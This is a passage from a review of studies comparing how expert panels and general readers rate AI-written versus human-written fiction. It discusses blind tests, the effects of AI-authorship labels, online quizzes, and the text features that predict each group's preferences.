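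Characters could also appear without warning and vanish without affecting the story. One judge remembered "terrible beasts" that lasted half a paragraph. Machine dialogue tended to state feelings and situations outright, while real people often answer indirectly and leave things unsaid. The judges also found metaphors that sounded literary but meant nothing, and they kept seeing the same words in different stories, including "tendrils", "etched" and "inky".

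The way the researchers produced the stories may have caused some of these faults. A model that has to lengthen a finished story repeatedly will probably add material after the natural ending or bring in characters the story doesn't need. The experiment had no unexpanded stories for comparison, so we can't tell how many of the weak endings were due to the expansion.

### A novelist against GPT-4

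*Pron vs Prompt* (Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo with Patricio Pron, a prize-winning author whom the magazine *Granta* had named among the best young novelists in Spanish. Each made up 30 titles for imaginary films, then wrote a synopsis of about 600 words for each of the 60 titles. GPT-4 Turbo wrote one version of each synopsis in Spanish and another in English.

Six literary critics and scholars scored the synopses from 0 to 3 on several qualities. Three compared Pron's Spanish synopses with GPT-4's Spanish ones. The other three, who were bilingual, compared the same Pron synopses with GPT-4's English ones.

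Pron scored higher than GPT-4 on every quality. His average for creativity was 1.94, about twice GPT-4's in both English and Spanish. For originality of style he averaged 1.70, while GPT-4 averaged 0.63 in English and 0.36 in Spanish. GPT-4 received the top mark for creativity in 11 of 360 judgements, but no two judges gave it that mark for the same text.

GPT-4 wrote better when Pron supplied the title. Its marks were 57 percent higher for originality of style and 45 percent higher for suitability for an anthology than when it used its own titles. The judges don't seem to have rated the texts higher just because the titles were better, since Pron's own synopses scored no better under his titles than under GPT-4's. He told the researchers that he had disliked GPT-4's titles and tried to take them in completely different directions.

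The contest covers one model and one unusually good writer. A synopsis also gives a writer little chance to show skill with scenes or dialogue. The researchers chose not to refine their instructions to GPT-4, because they thought careful prompting would make the result a collaboration. They accept that other prompts might have produced better texts.

### Endings for Japanese stories

For *How Creative is AI writing?*, Asano and Bastos (2026) recruited 60 people through creative writing, publishing and Japanese literature circles in the summer of 2024, and 58 gave valid responses. They read the openings of 25 Japanese stories by professional or amateur writers and ranked four endings for each. One was the original. ChatGPT-4 wrote another from the opening alone and a third from detailed instructions. The fourth was a collaboration, in which the human author rewrote or edited the model's text.

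The researchers gave 10 points for first place, 7 for second, 4 for third and 1 for last. Endings ranked at random would total 137.5 points on average over 25 stories.

| Ending | Average total |
|---|---:|
| Model and human author together | 145.0 |
| Human author alone | 139.6 |
| Model with detailed instructions | 134.6 |
| Model without guidance | 130.7 |

Only the gap between the first and last rows is clearly larger than chance would produce. The human endings, the collaborations and the endings from detailed instructions were statistically indistinguishable. But readers disagreed most about the human endings, with scores ranging from very high to very low, and least about the collaborations.

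Asano and Bastos also describe the collaborations as the least original endings. This conclusion depends on focus groups with seven of the readers, because readers in the experiment only ranked the endings from best to worst. The focus group participants found the collaborations polished and safe. They said the writers of the human originals implied emotion without stating it, and one participant named clichéd positive remarks as a sign of machine writing.

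Several features of the experiment may have helped the model. It always continued an opening written by a person, so it had characters, a setting and a style to follow. Some human endings came from early chapters of longer works and seemed to skip parts of the plot. The readers also finished the whole survey in 60 to 150 minutes, or at most a minute and a half for each of the 100 endings, while the *New Yorker* judges had two hours or more for four stories. A smooth ending may do better in a quick reading than one whose meaning takes time to notice.

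### Later models

All four of these panels judged models from 2023 or 2024. So did the 28 graduate-trained judges in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* They preferred the human excerpt 82.7 percent of the time when the model was only prompted, but favoured the machine's excerpt after the model was fine-tuned. The judges had written the human excerpts themselves, though none judged their own work.

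Writers have since commented on a 2025 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not in a blind test. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind writing tool that plans a story scene by scene before producing a script. In three-hour sessions, 25 playwrights, performers, academics and other professionals tried the tool and discussed the results.

The writers praised the structure of the machine's work. One said the machine was terrific at breaking an idea into "a perfectly workable scene", and would have been fairly happy with its script as a first draft from a human writer. They were less impressed by its style, which they called "generic", "corny" and "creative 101". Attempts to make it write like Brecht or Pinter failed, and one writer said it did not understand irony or satire at all.

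These complaints resemble those of the *New Yorker* judges, even though Fabula plans its characters' motives and the story's surprises in advance. But the participants knew they were using a machine and had no human scripts for comparison, so their comments can't show how Fabula would do in a blind test. Fabula has also used newer Gemini models since February 2026.

Two other blind comparisons used human judges who were not necessarily writers or critics, and their results conflict. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), 18 "well-trained" annotators judged the human narrative more creative in 88 of 100 pairs. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), evaluators found human and machine stories similar across 11 aspects of creativity. The only two significant differences, in authenticity and elaboration, favoured the machine stories.

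### Unequal opponents

The two panels of 2023 reached different results partly because the human writers were so different. Editors at a leading magazine had chosen every *New Yorker* story for publication, while the models' stories were checked only for length. The *New Yorker* stories beat the models' stories 89 percent of the time, which shows that the models could not match work of that standard, but not that they wrote worse than most people, or even most published authors.

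The tasks were also unequal. The *New Yorker* authors had written whatever they liked, while the models had to build a story around somebody else's plot. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams think these differences in the writers' quality and freedom are the main reasons the models did so much better in their own study.

*Pron vs Prompt* helps to separate the effect of the unequal task from that of the writer's skill. Pron had to write to assigned titles, half of which he disliked, and he still won easily, so the unequal task can't fully explain the models' defeats. The human writer's skill probably matters a good deal, since GPT-4 lost to Pron, an exceptional novelist, in 2024, while an earlier version had at least equalled five students.

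Chakrabarty and colleagues considered adding stories by amateurs but decided against it because of the cost, because the line between amateur and expert is unclear, and because an amateur can write an excellent story. Crowd workers were also unsuitable, since earlier research suggested that a third or more of them used language models to do their tasks. These are good practical reasons, but as a result the experiment had no human writers of middling ability. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams recruited some from student volunteers, although only five took part.

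### Recognising the machine

A blind evaluation prevents bias only if the judges can't guess who wrote what. The *New Yorker* judges often could, attributing more than 80 percent of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stories to AI. One said that reading the machine stories had become like reading several works by the same author. The critics in the Pron contest also got better at spotting GPT-4's texts as they read more of them. Every English text the bilingual judges read was by GPT-4, so the language could have revealed the author, but on average they guessed no better than the other judges.

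Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that their experts recognised machine stories by faults in the writing, such as poor endings and missing subtext, so recognition and low marks had the same cause. This is convincing when the fault is a character who disappears after half a paragraph, but less so when it is a word like "tendrils", which does little harm in one story and irritates only judges who have seen it in several others.

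Claude's results suggest that bias against machines was not the main reason for the low scores. Experts attributed Claude's stories to an amateur more often than to a machine. If they had been marking stories down for seeming artificial, Claude should have scored far better than GPT-4, but it passed 30.0 percent of the tests, compared with GPT-4's 27.9 percent. Claude came second in the rankings almost twice as often as GPT-4, so a smaller bias remains possible.

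Professionals do not always recognise machine writing either. In an informal test of short fantasy pieces, the fantasy novelist Lawrence (2025) asked the contributing authors which ones were by AI. The first to reply got four of five guesses wrong and ranked two GPT-5 stories highest. This is only one person, but GPT-5 was newer than any model in the expert panels. Readers in the Japanese focus groups were also unsure, and one said she could pick out the machine endings about half the time.

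A dispute over the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize shows how hard it can be, outside an experiment, to tell whether a human or a machine wrote a story. Scroll.in reports that a writer and researcher claimed parts of "The Serpent in the Grove", Jamir Nazir's winning story for the Caribbean region, were typical of ChatGPT's style. *Granta*, which had published the story, put it through the chatbot Claude. According to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026), Claude's answer was that a human had almost certainly not written it unaided, while Nazir insists that the story is his own work.

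After examining the winners' drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, the Commonwealth Foundation declared itself satisfied in its *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that none of them had used AI to write their stories. Claude's opinion is weak evidence against those records. When Lawrence asked ChatGPT which pieces in his test were by AI, it did badly even though it had written the AI pieces itself. If the Foundation is right, readers who look for machine style can mistake a person's prose for a machine's, and the same could happen to the human stories in a blind panel.

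### The experts' taste

The 14 tests came from people with a particular literary education, and Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given the tests a Western, "highbrow" bias. One test favours several points of view and another rewards original form, so a good story told from a single point of view or in a traditional form could lose a point. The researchers therefore don't present the tests as a universal standard. They also argue that complete agreement between experts shouldn't be expected, because differences of opinion are part of judging creative work.

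The choice of criteria can also make a gap look larger or smaller. Marco and colleagues left grammar, coherence and fluency out of their marking scheme because earlier research had shown models were good at them. This made sense for a contest about creativity, but it removed the qualities on which GPT-4 was most likely to equal Pron. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams used criteria from university teaching, including one for spelling, punctuation and layout. GPT-4 scored 8.4 on that criterion and the students 7.3, which added about a point to the model's lead.

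Asking readers for a ranking avoids a fixed list of criteria, but the ranking still depends on taste. Several members of the Japanese focus groups admitted that their rankings reflected personal preference, and some had put the human ending last because they disliked its style.

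## Blind and labelled judgements by general readers

Editors, critics and writing students are a small part of the reading public. Other adults have often rated machine stories at least as highly as human ones. But they tend to rate a story lower when they believe a machine wrote it, even if a person did. Researchers who tell readers whether a person or a machine wrote a story therefore have to separate readers' opinions of the text from their opinions of its source.

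### Six stories with true and false labels

In *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026), Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University separated the effect of a story's text from the effect of its label. They used six short stories on similar themes, three by people and three by ChatGPT, and each participant read one. They told half the participants that a person had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who wrote it. Human and machine stories had the same mix of labels, so a difference between their average ratings had to come from the texts. Both labels went on the same six stories, so a difference between the ratings for each label couldn't come from the texts.

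According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6 percent higher for quality and 8 percent higher for engagement. Believing that a person had written the story raised ratings by about 3 percent.

Suppose that a human story gets a quality score of 100 when readers think ChatGPT wrote it. If the two effects simply add up, the scores would be:

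| | Readers told "ChatGPT" | Readers told "a person" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human story | 100 | 103 |
| ChatGPT story | 106 | 109 |

The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) quotes a statement from Cambridge University Press, the journal's publisher, confirming that machine stories with a human label received the highest ratings. The exact scores in the table are only calculated, but they show how the two effects compare in size. With correct labels on both, the ChatGPT story would still score higher, 106 to 103.

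Sample sizes differ between accounts of the study. The preprint's abstract gives 1,498 people for this experiment and 905 for two later ones, a total of 2,403. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, which describes the published version, gives 1,682 and 905. That total is 2,587, which some press reports give as "over 2,500". Neither account explains the extra 184 people in the first experiment. Each person in that experiment read only one story, according to both the abstract and the MIT article, although Il Foglio writes that each participant read all six. These readers could therefore compare their story only with fiction they remembered, and were not choosing between a human story and a machine story.

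The large number of readers doesn't make up for the small number of stories. Suppose the average ratings of individual human stories have a standard deviation of half a point on a seven-point scale, and machine stories vary by the same amount. With three of each, the gap between the human and machine averages would typically shift by about 0.4 points from one choice of stories to another, however many people read them. A 6 percent advantage over an average of 5 is only 0.3 points. Matching the themes helps, but three stories by other people might have been rated higher than ChatGPT's. The abstract also identifies the model only as "ChatGPT", a name that has covered systems of very different ability.

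In the two later experiments, each participant read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and tried to pick out the human one. They were right 39 percent of the time in one experiment and 52 percent in the other. The abstract correctly describes this as no better than chance, but 39 percent is well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Even if only 200 of the 905 people took part in that experiment, guessing would produce a result so far from 50 percent only about once in 500 attempts. Most readers in that experiment took the machine's story for the human one, so they had probably noticed a real difference between the stories and misread what it meant.

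People who reported more experience with AI did better at this task, while those who reported more knowledge of fiction did not. Il Foglio quotes Weisberg as saying that people who claimed a literary background were less accurate. This doesn't contradict the panels in which experts recognised most of the machine stories, because describing oneself as well read is different from having taught or edited fiction for a living.

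### Comparisons without labels

General readers have also favoured machine writing when told nothing about the author. Chakrabarty and colleagues showed their imitations of famous authors to 516 college-educated general readers as well as to the trained ones. For writing quality, the general readers preferred excerpts by prompted 2024 models to those by graduate writers, with an odds ratio of 1.82. By the square-root rule, they chose the machine's excerpt about 57 percent of the time, with a range of 50 to 62 percent across models. They had no significant preference when asked which excerpt was closer to the famous author's style.

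That is a modest majority, and it concerns short excerpts with ready-made plots. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation* (2024) similarly reports that raters without expertise found model-written short stories more creative than human-written ones. *The Reader is the Metric* cites a comparison in which readers rated a small language model's film synopses above the average human writer's. Patricio Pron easily beat a much larger model at the same kind of task, but his judges were critics and scholars.

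*Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) reports a much smaller experiment, held in January 2025 at the public library in Mortara, a small town in northern Italy. Twenty volunteers read "L'incosciente" ("The Reckless Man"), a 1954 story by the famous writer Alberto Moravia, and two stories that ChatGPT-4o had written in imitation of its plot and style. Geometric shapes replaced the titles, and Farrell did not mention AI until everyone had finished. Two volunteers did not rate all three stories, which left 18 sets of scores.

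| Story | Length in words | Average score (0–10) | Standard deviation | First places, including ties |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Moravia | 1,807 | 6.83 | 1.71 | 6 |
| ChatGPT-4o, "hexagon" | 1,626 | 7.33 | 2.32 | 9 |
| ChatGPT-4o, "star" | 1,331 | 7.42 | 1.93 | 7 |

Farrell describes the differences as modest, and they are small enough to be due to chance. The count of first places also overstates the machine's advantage, because two of the three stories were by ChatGPT. Readers choosing at random would have given Moravia about seven of the 22 first places, and he got six. The experiment is fair evidence that these readers had no strong preference for Moravia, but it doesn't show that they preferred the machine.

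The readers' comments are more informative than their scores. Readers praised Moravia's humour, dialogue and characters, but some found the story slow, wordy or confusing. They described the machine stories as fluid and emotionally effective, but complained of clichés, moralising and predictable plots. When asked whether they recognised the author, readers suggested the Italian writers Cesare Pavese and Italo Calvino for the machine stories. Moravia's story reminded one reader of a novel by an English author, apparently Nick Hornby. Nobody mentioned the grammatical errors or English-influenced phrasing that earlier participants, who were translators and translation students asked to detect AI, had noticed in the same machine stories.

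The blinding was good but not perfect. Farrell lives in Mortara, and at least two participants knew about his research. One of them, who taught French at a university and regularly checked students' work for AI, identified both machine stories but still gave them scores of 5 and 7.

### Online quizzes

People who choose to take an online quiz may differ from other readers. Mark Lawrence's test of short fantasy pieces, which fooled one of its contributors, was also a public quiz on his blog. He and three other professional authors each wrote one story, and GPT-5 wrote four on the same subject. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that the pieces were about 350 words each and that visitors rated each one and guessed whether a person or a machine had written it. The AI stories had the higher average rating.

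AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* calls the 964 voters a "statistically-significant number" and suggests that fans of Lawrence are better read than most people. A number of voters can't be statistically significant, though 964 is plenty for measuring what these voters thought. They may not resemble other readers, since they had followed a fantasy writer's blog or a link to it, and chose to take a test about AI. On average, they correctly guessed the author of three stories out of eight, one fewer than expected by chance.

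A much larger quiz in *The New York Times* drew about 86,000 readers, of whom 54 percent chose the AI passage. With so many readers, chance could shift that figure by only a fraction of a percentage point. But the readers were not selected to represent the public, and adding more of the same kind would not fix that. Choosing a passage also requires less of a reader than finishing a story. The quizzes usefully agree with the experiments on the direction of the preference, but their size shouldn't give them extra weight.

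GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest model named in these comparisons. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026), an American radio episode broadcast on 2 December, still discussed the results from *Bot or not*. General readers might respond differently to the much stronger models of late 2026, whose prose may have different patterns and faults.

### Readers who found human stories more absorbing

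Some experiments have favoured human stories. They mostly measured narrative transportation, psychologists' term for the feeling of being carried into a story's world, which combines attention, mental imagery and emotion. Chu and Liu describe their own research in *Your favorite story won't be written by AI* (Stuff, 2024). They had ChatGPT write three narratives and asked more than 2,000 people to rate how engaged they felt by human or machine stories, half of them labelled as AI-written and half as human-written. In three experiments, people generally found the human stories more transporting, whichever label they saw.

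Chu and Liu call their results mixed. *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), an article from Chu's university, the University of Florida, describes ChatGPT's stories as "nearly as good" as the human ones. Chu credits ChatGPT with writing consistently and logically, but it was weaker at drawing readers in.

An experiment with 200 stories and 380 readers also found that people were less absorbed by ChatGPT's stories. The researchers traced the difference to personal pronouns, such as "she" and "I", which were rarer in the machine stories. Pronouns may be a sign of how closely a story stays with its characters. A writer who follows one woman through a scene will keep calling her "she", while one who describes a town or a lesson about life has less need for such pronouns. If so, replacing a few names with pronouns seems unlikely to make a dull story absorbing.

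The Institute for Public Relations' *Do people like scripts written by humans or AI better?* summarises Rachel Son and colleagues' May 2023 survey of 260 American adults. Readers of a human script and readers of a machine script did not differ in understanding, focus or emotional engagement.

These findings conflict with *Bot or not*, where readers found the ChatGPT stories more absorbing. The models may have been different, and ChatGPT changed a good deal over these years. The choice of stories could also reverse the result when each side has only a few. One unusually good or bad story would hardly affect the average in the experiment with 200 stories, so on this point it deserves more confidence than those with three machine stories, even though it had far fewer readers than *Bot or not*. However, it can't show what readers would make of a newer model. Absorption also isn't the same as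 quality, since a reader can race through a story and still think it badly written.

### The effect of an AI label

To find out whether people prefer human authors, researchers can give everyone the same text and change only the stated author. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) did this in two preregistered experiments, using only stories written by people. Readers who thought an AI had written a contemporary story were less absorbed in it than readers who thought a person had. The effect was smaller for science fiction, as the researchers had expected.

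The largest body of evidence comes from 16 experiments with 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that disclosing the use of AI lowered ratings of creative writing by 6.2 percent on average. The researchers tried changing the perspective of the text, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but co-author Justin Berg says none of these reliably reduced the penalty. The results appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* (Dolan, 2026, *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*). At least one of the experiments used poems by ChatGPT, so the results are not all about fiction.

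*Know Your Author* seems to contradict this research, since its labels had no reliable effect. The experiment, also preregistered, used two summer stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each participant read one story, which was credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", credited to Claude, or shown without an author. They rated it from 1 to 7 for creativity, enjoyment, originality and whether they would recommend it.

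| Label | Readers | Average rating | Typical guess at writing time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human | 77 | 4.72 | 148 minutes |
| AI | 83 | 4.52 | 6 minutes |
| None | 94 | 4.37 | 75 minutes |

In *Know Your Author*, the average rating was 0.20 points, or about 4 percent, lower with the AI label than with the human label. This gap was not unusually small. It falls between the 3 percent in *Bot or not* and the 6.2 percent in the 16 experiments, although percentages on different scales are only roughly comparable. But the study had too few readers to tell whether a gap of that size was real. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a 95 percent confidence interval from a penalty of about 0.64 points for the AI label to a benefit of about 0.24. The study would have needed about 770 readers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.20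 points.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible with a small penalty for the AI label. In *Know Your Author*, the stories with no label received the lowest rating, which counts against the idea that naming an AI lowers ratings. If that ordering is not due to chance, readers may like being told about an author of any kind. The researchers removed 43 of the original 300 participants for failing to remember which label they had seen. This is reasonable for studying the effect of a label that readers notice, but many people overlook bylines, so the effect of disclosure on all readers could be smaller.

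The average effect of an AI label can also hide opposite reactions. In *Know Your Author*, people with a low opinion of AI were more willing to recommend a story labelled as human-written than one labelled as AI-written, while people with a high opinion made little distinction. In *Bot or not*, participants with more positive views of AI tended to give higher ratings to stories labelled as AI-written. The penalty for an AI label in any experiment will therefore depend partly on how many sceptics take part, and it may change as public opinion of AI changes.

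Readers' guesses about writing time suggest one reason for the penalty. They thought that the same 200 words had taken "J. Taylor" about two and a half hours and Claude six minutes. Within each group, those who guessed a longer time tended to enjoy the story more, with a correlation of 0.37 among readers who saw the AI label. People may value a story more when they think somebody worked hard on it, or readers who enjoyed the story may have assumed it took longer. The researchers suggest testing this by telling people how much effort went into the writing.

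A lower rating doesn't always make readers less willing to buy or read a story. In an experiment described in The Conversation's *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories* (2025), everyone read the same ChatGPT story, but some believed a person had written it. Those who knew it was AI-generated rated it lower, but were willing to spend as much money and time on it as the others. Publishers and booksellers can be less tolerant. Marketplace reports that authors have lost publishing deals, or had their books pulled from shelves, after people accused them of using AI.

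Il Foglio concludes that the label effect is an aesthetic prejudice. This is reasonable if a quality rating is supposed to describe only the text, which is the same under either label. But people can have other reasons for reading. Someone who reads a story about grief partly to learn how another person lived through it loses something on discovering that no such person exists. Weisberg argues similarly that, for writers, fiction is also a means of self-expression and reflection. Readers who give a lower mark for enjoyment may then be honestly reporting a different experience, though a lower mark for the quality of the prose would be harder to defend.

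### Why labels can't explain blind preferences

In a blind test, a preference for human authors can affect the result only through readers' guesses about who wrote each story, and general readers guess too badly for this to matter much. Suppose readers score a story 3 percent higher when they believe a human wrote it. In the experiment where only 39 percent correctly identified the human story, the other 61 percent would give this bonus to the machine's story, for a net gain to the machine of less than 0.7 percent. At 52 percent accuracy, the human story would gain about 0.1 percent.

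Nor can loyalty to human authors explain Chu and Liu's result, since their readers found the human stories more absorbing under either label.

### Are machine stories easier to read?

Sears and Weisberg suggest that readers may like machine stories because the stories are easier to process and have explicit themes. This explanation is plausible but remains a proposal. Il Foglio presents easier reading as one of the study's findings, but the abstract describes ratings of quality and absorption and guesses about authorship, none of which measures how easy a story is to read.

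Some of the readers' comments in Mortara fit this. Readers called one of the ChatGPT stories clear and well structured, while some found Moravia's confusing or too long. Others thought Moravia's language was too simple, though many praised his story's flow. His story was also the longest of the three, so some readers may have grown tired of it.

In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation*, non-expert raters gave higher creativity marks to stories with greater linguistic complexity, measured by features such as the number of words. We might expect the opposite if readers simply rewarded easy reading. But a long story can still be easy to follow, especially if it explains what it means, and readers may rate impressive-looking prose as creative even if they wouldn't enjoy it as much.

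Cameron Jones, a psychologist at Stony Brook University who was not involved in *Bot or not*, gives a different explanation in comments quoted by Il Foglio. He compares the models to an average, inoffensive person who can appeal to nearly everyone. If that were the main reason for the models' success, readers should disagree less about machine stories than about human ones. In Mortara they disagreed more, as the standard deviations show, but 18 readers and three stories are too few to settle the matter.

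To test directly whether ease of reading affects preference, researchers could produce two versions of one story with the same events, one that states its theme and one that leaves it implied. They could time the readers, check what they understood and ask how much they liked the story. Doing this with both human-written and machine-written originals would show whether readers prefer the version that states its theme in both cases.

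## Why trained and general readers disagree, and what fine-tuning changes

The expert panels and the general-reader experiments used different stories as well as different readers. The critics who preferred Patricio Pron to GPT-4 never read the six stories in *Bot or not*, so the results could differ because of the readers' tastes or because of the texts. Researchers have tried to explain the disagreement by measuring the stories that each group liked, and by giving both groups the same stories.

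### A model of each reader's taste

*The Reader is the Metric* combines five existing datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 annotators. Three come from panels described earlier: the student markers of *A Confederacy of Models*, the critics of *Pron vs Prompt* and the judges of the *New Yorker* stories. In the fourth, business students rated film synopses of about 80 words, half of them written by a small fine-tuned model. The fifth, HANNA, contains crowd workers' ratings of 96 human stories and 960 by older systems such as GPT-2.

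The researchers measured 17 reference-free features of every text. Some describe the sentences, including their average length and how deeply their clauses are nested. Others describe emotional tone, the range of topics, coherence, or how easily a language model could predict the words.

The starting idea is that readers add up a story's features, giving each one a weight according to how much they care about it:

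U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₇x₁₇

The x values are the story's features, the w values are one reader's weights, and U is the story's appeal to that reader. Here is an invented example with only two features, each scored out of ten:

| | Ease of reading | Variety of themes | Appeal to Ann (weights 0.8, 0.2) | Appeal to Ben (weights 0.3, 0.7) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First story | 8 | 3 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
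| Second story | 4 | 9 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

Ann prefers the first story and Ben the second, although they agree completely about what each story is like.

The models the researchers fitted were more complicated. They rescaled each annotator's marks to run from 0 to 1, then took every pair of stories the annotator had marked differently and subtracted one story's features from the other's. They used these differences to train a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, to predict which story the annotator preferred. Random forests predicted better than a simpler model close to the weighted sum, so the features probably interact. For example, a reader might enjoy long sentences only when the words are easy.

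A random forest also shows how much each feature helped it sort the pairs. The researchers used these importance scores to divide the annotators into two groups, without using information about their training. Most of the business students and crowd workers ended up in one group and most of the critics and *New Yorker* judges in the other, while the student markers were split between them.

The important features in the general readers' group included sentence length, nested clauses, vocabulary and readability, while those in the experts' group included the range of topics, variation in sentence length, the variety of rhetorical devices, and emotional tone. An importance score doesn't show whether readers want more or less of a feature, so the researchers inferred the direction from the texts each group tended to prefer. The machine synopses, for instance, had longer sentences than the human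 ones (an average of 28 words against 25) but were easier to read by a standard formula.

The claim that general readers prefer a richer vocabulary is harder to accept. It depends on average diversity scores of −239 for the machine synopses and −646 for the human ones, but the formula divides one count by another, so it can't produce a negative score.

### How often each group chose the machine

The researchers also calculated how often annotators favoured a machine text over a human one in four of the datasets:

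| Dataset | Human writers | Readers | Machine text preferred |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Film synopses, small model | Average writers | Business students | 57.59% |
| *A Confederacy of Models* | Writing students | Writing students | 22.95% |
| *Pron vs Prompt* | Patricio Pron | Critics and scholars | 13.12% |
| *New Yorker* stories | Professional authors | Writers, teachers and agents | 2.16% |

The second figure covers all twelve models, including weak ones such as Alpaca, so it is consistent with GPT-4 having received the highest marks in that contest.

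The machine did best where its texts were hardest to tell from human ones by their features. When the researchers plotted the synopses, human and machine texts overlapped heavily, and readers' favourites clustered in the overlap. About 50 of the 61 machine synopses were in that region, compared with about 39 of the 61 human ones. Pron's synopses hardly overlapped with GPT-4's, and the critics' favourites were all on his side of the plot.

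### Less coherent by one measure, more by another

The texts that experts favoured had lower scores on one measure of local coherence. It represents the meaning of each sentence as a list of numbers and averages the similarity between neighbouring sentences. A second measure counts how many of the people and things in two neighbouring sentences appear in both, with a bonus if they keep the same grammatical role. The two measures rank human and machine texts in opposite orders:

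| Writer | Similarity of neighbouring sentences | Continuity of people and things |
|---|---:|---:|
| *New Yorker* authors | 0.306 | 0.121 |
| Claude 1.3 | 0.353 | 0.063 |
| GPT-4 | 0.356 | 0.049 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.414 | 0.048 |
| Patricio Pron | 0.324 | 0.084 |
| GPT-4 (against Pron) | 0.476 | 0.038 |

A writer could produce the human pattern by staying with the same characters while the events move on. In the earlier Mara passage, the biscuit tin recurs, but the text jumps from a hungry boy to a beach to a mouthful of shortbread. Three sentences on the sadness of the sea, by contrast, will score well for similarity even if nothing happens in them.

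Higher similarity between sentences is therefore not a reliable sign of better writing. Unconnected sentences score lowest and sentences that repeat one another score highest, so the best value must be somewhere in between, and it may differ between a film synopsis and a literary story. A program that rewarded only similarity would have ranked GPT-3.5 first among the four writers in the *New Yorker* comparison, where the judges gave it the lowest marks.

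Low similarity doesn't indicate quality either. Human synopses also had lower similarity scores than the small model's (0.263 against 0.283), but the business students slightly preferred the model's. In both cases the human-written texts had lower similarity, whether or not readers preferred them.

### Taste, or different texts?

The data are observational, so they can't establish that the two profiles explain the disagreement. No critic rated the short synopses and no business student read the *New Yorker* stories, and the writers, models and story lengths also differed between datasets.

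A feature's importance score measures how useful it is for predicting a critic's choices, but the feature may not be the reason for those choices. GPT-4's synopses were much more cheerful than Pron's, with an average sentiment of 0.78 against 0.05. Cheerfulness would therefore be a very useful predictor in a random forest trained on a critic who nearly always chose Pron, even if the critic had never thought about it and was objecting to the plots. Pron also wrote in Spanish, so the scores for his synopses come from either a translation or the Spanish originals, and some of the tools, such as the readability formula, were not designed for Spanish.

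Some of the individual models had very little training data, since each student marker read 13 stories, fewer than the number of features. The researchers tested the models on pairs left out of training, but the individual stories in those pairs could have appeared in training as part of other pairs.

HANNA provides some support for the profiles. Its crowd workers rated the human stories above the machine ones on every criterion, while the business students leaned towards the machine stories. Most people in both groups had the same profile, so the profiles can't simply reflect which stories a reader preferred. HANNA also shows that general readers don't favour machine stories regardless of quality, because its crowd workers preferred the human stories to those from weak systems.

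The researchers accept that their method can't establish causes, and that doing so would require changing one feature while holding the others constant. A simpler improvement is to have trained and general readers judge the same texts.

### Two experts, 96 general readers and three AI judges

In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024) asked 60 people and 60 language models to write stories of up to five sentences. The stories were to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and avoid the obvious storyline. After the researchers removed one participant and the stories of unsuitable length, 431 stories remained.

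Two experts rated all of them without knowing who wrote which. These were graduate psychology students with creative writing experience, so they had less literary training than the novelists and teachers on other panels. A group of 96 general readers rated 273 of the stories, with five readers for each. Three AI judges (Claude, Gemini and GPT-4) also rated the full set. The average creativity ratings out of five were:

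| Judges | Human stories | Machine stories | Correct guesses about the author |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
| General readers | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
| AI judges | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

Rating the same texts, the experts preferred the human stories and the general readers preferred the machine stories, each by more than a point, so differences between the stories used can't fully explain earlier conflicting results. Unlike the readers in *Bot or not*, these general readers recognised most of the machine stories, and still rated them higher. If knowing that a machine wrote a story lowered their ratings, the effect was too small to change the result. The experts almost always identified the author correctly, so some bias is harder to rule out in their ratings.

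To see which properties went with high ratings, Ismayilzada and colleagues fitted a regression for each group. A positive number in this table means that stories with more of the property tended to get higher ratings, and a dash means that the link could easily be chance:

| Property of the story | Experts | General readers | AI judges |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Difference in meaning from the other stories | 0.56 | −0.32 | −0.58 |
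| Number of different words | – | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Novelty (unusual spread of meanings among its main words) | – | −0.20 | −0.21 |
| Surprise (change in that spread between sentences) | 0.09 | – | −0.08 |
| Variety of phrasing | 0.09 | – | – |

Like the general readers, the AI judges preferred wordier stories. This partly agrees with *The Reader is the Metric*, which found that longer sentences and a wide vocabulary mattered to general readers. Experts gave higher ratings to stories that differed from the rest.

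However, a story's difference from the others is hard to separate from its human authorship, because the machine stories resembled one another in theme and wording. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the machine stories, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human stories. A group that preferred human stories for any reason would therefore probably appear to like difference, and a group that preferred machine stories would appear to dislike it.

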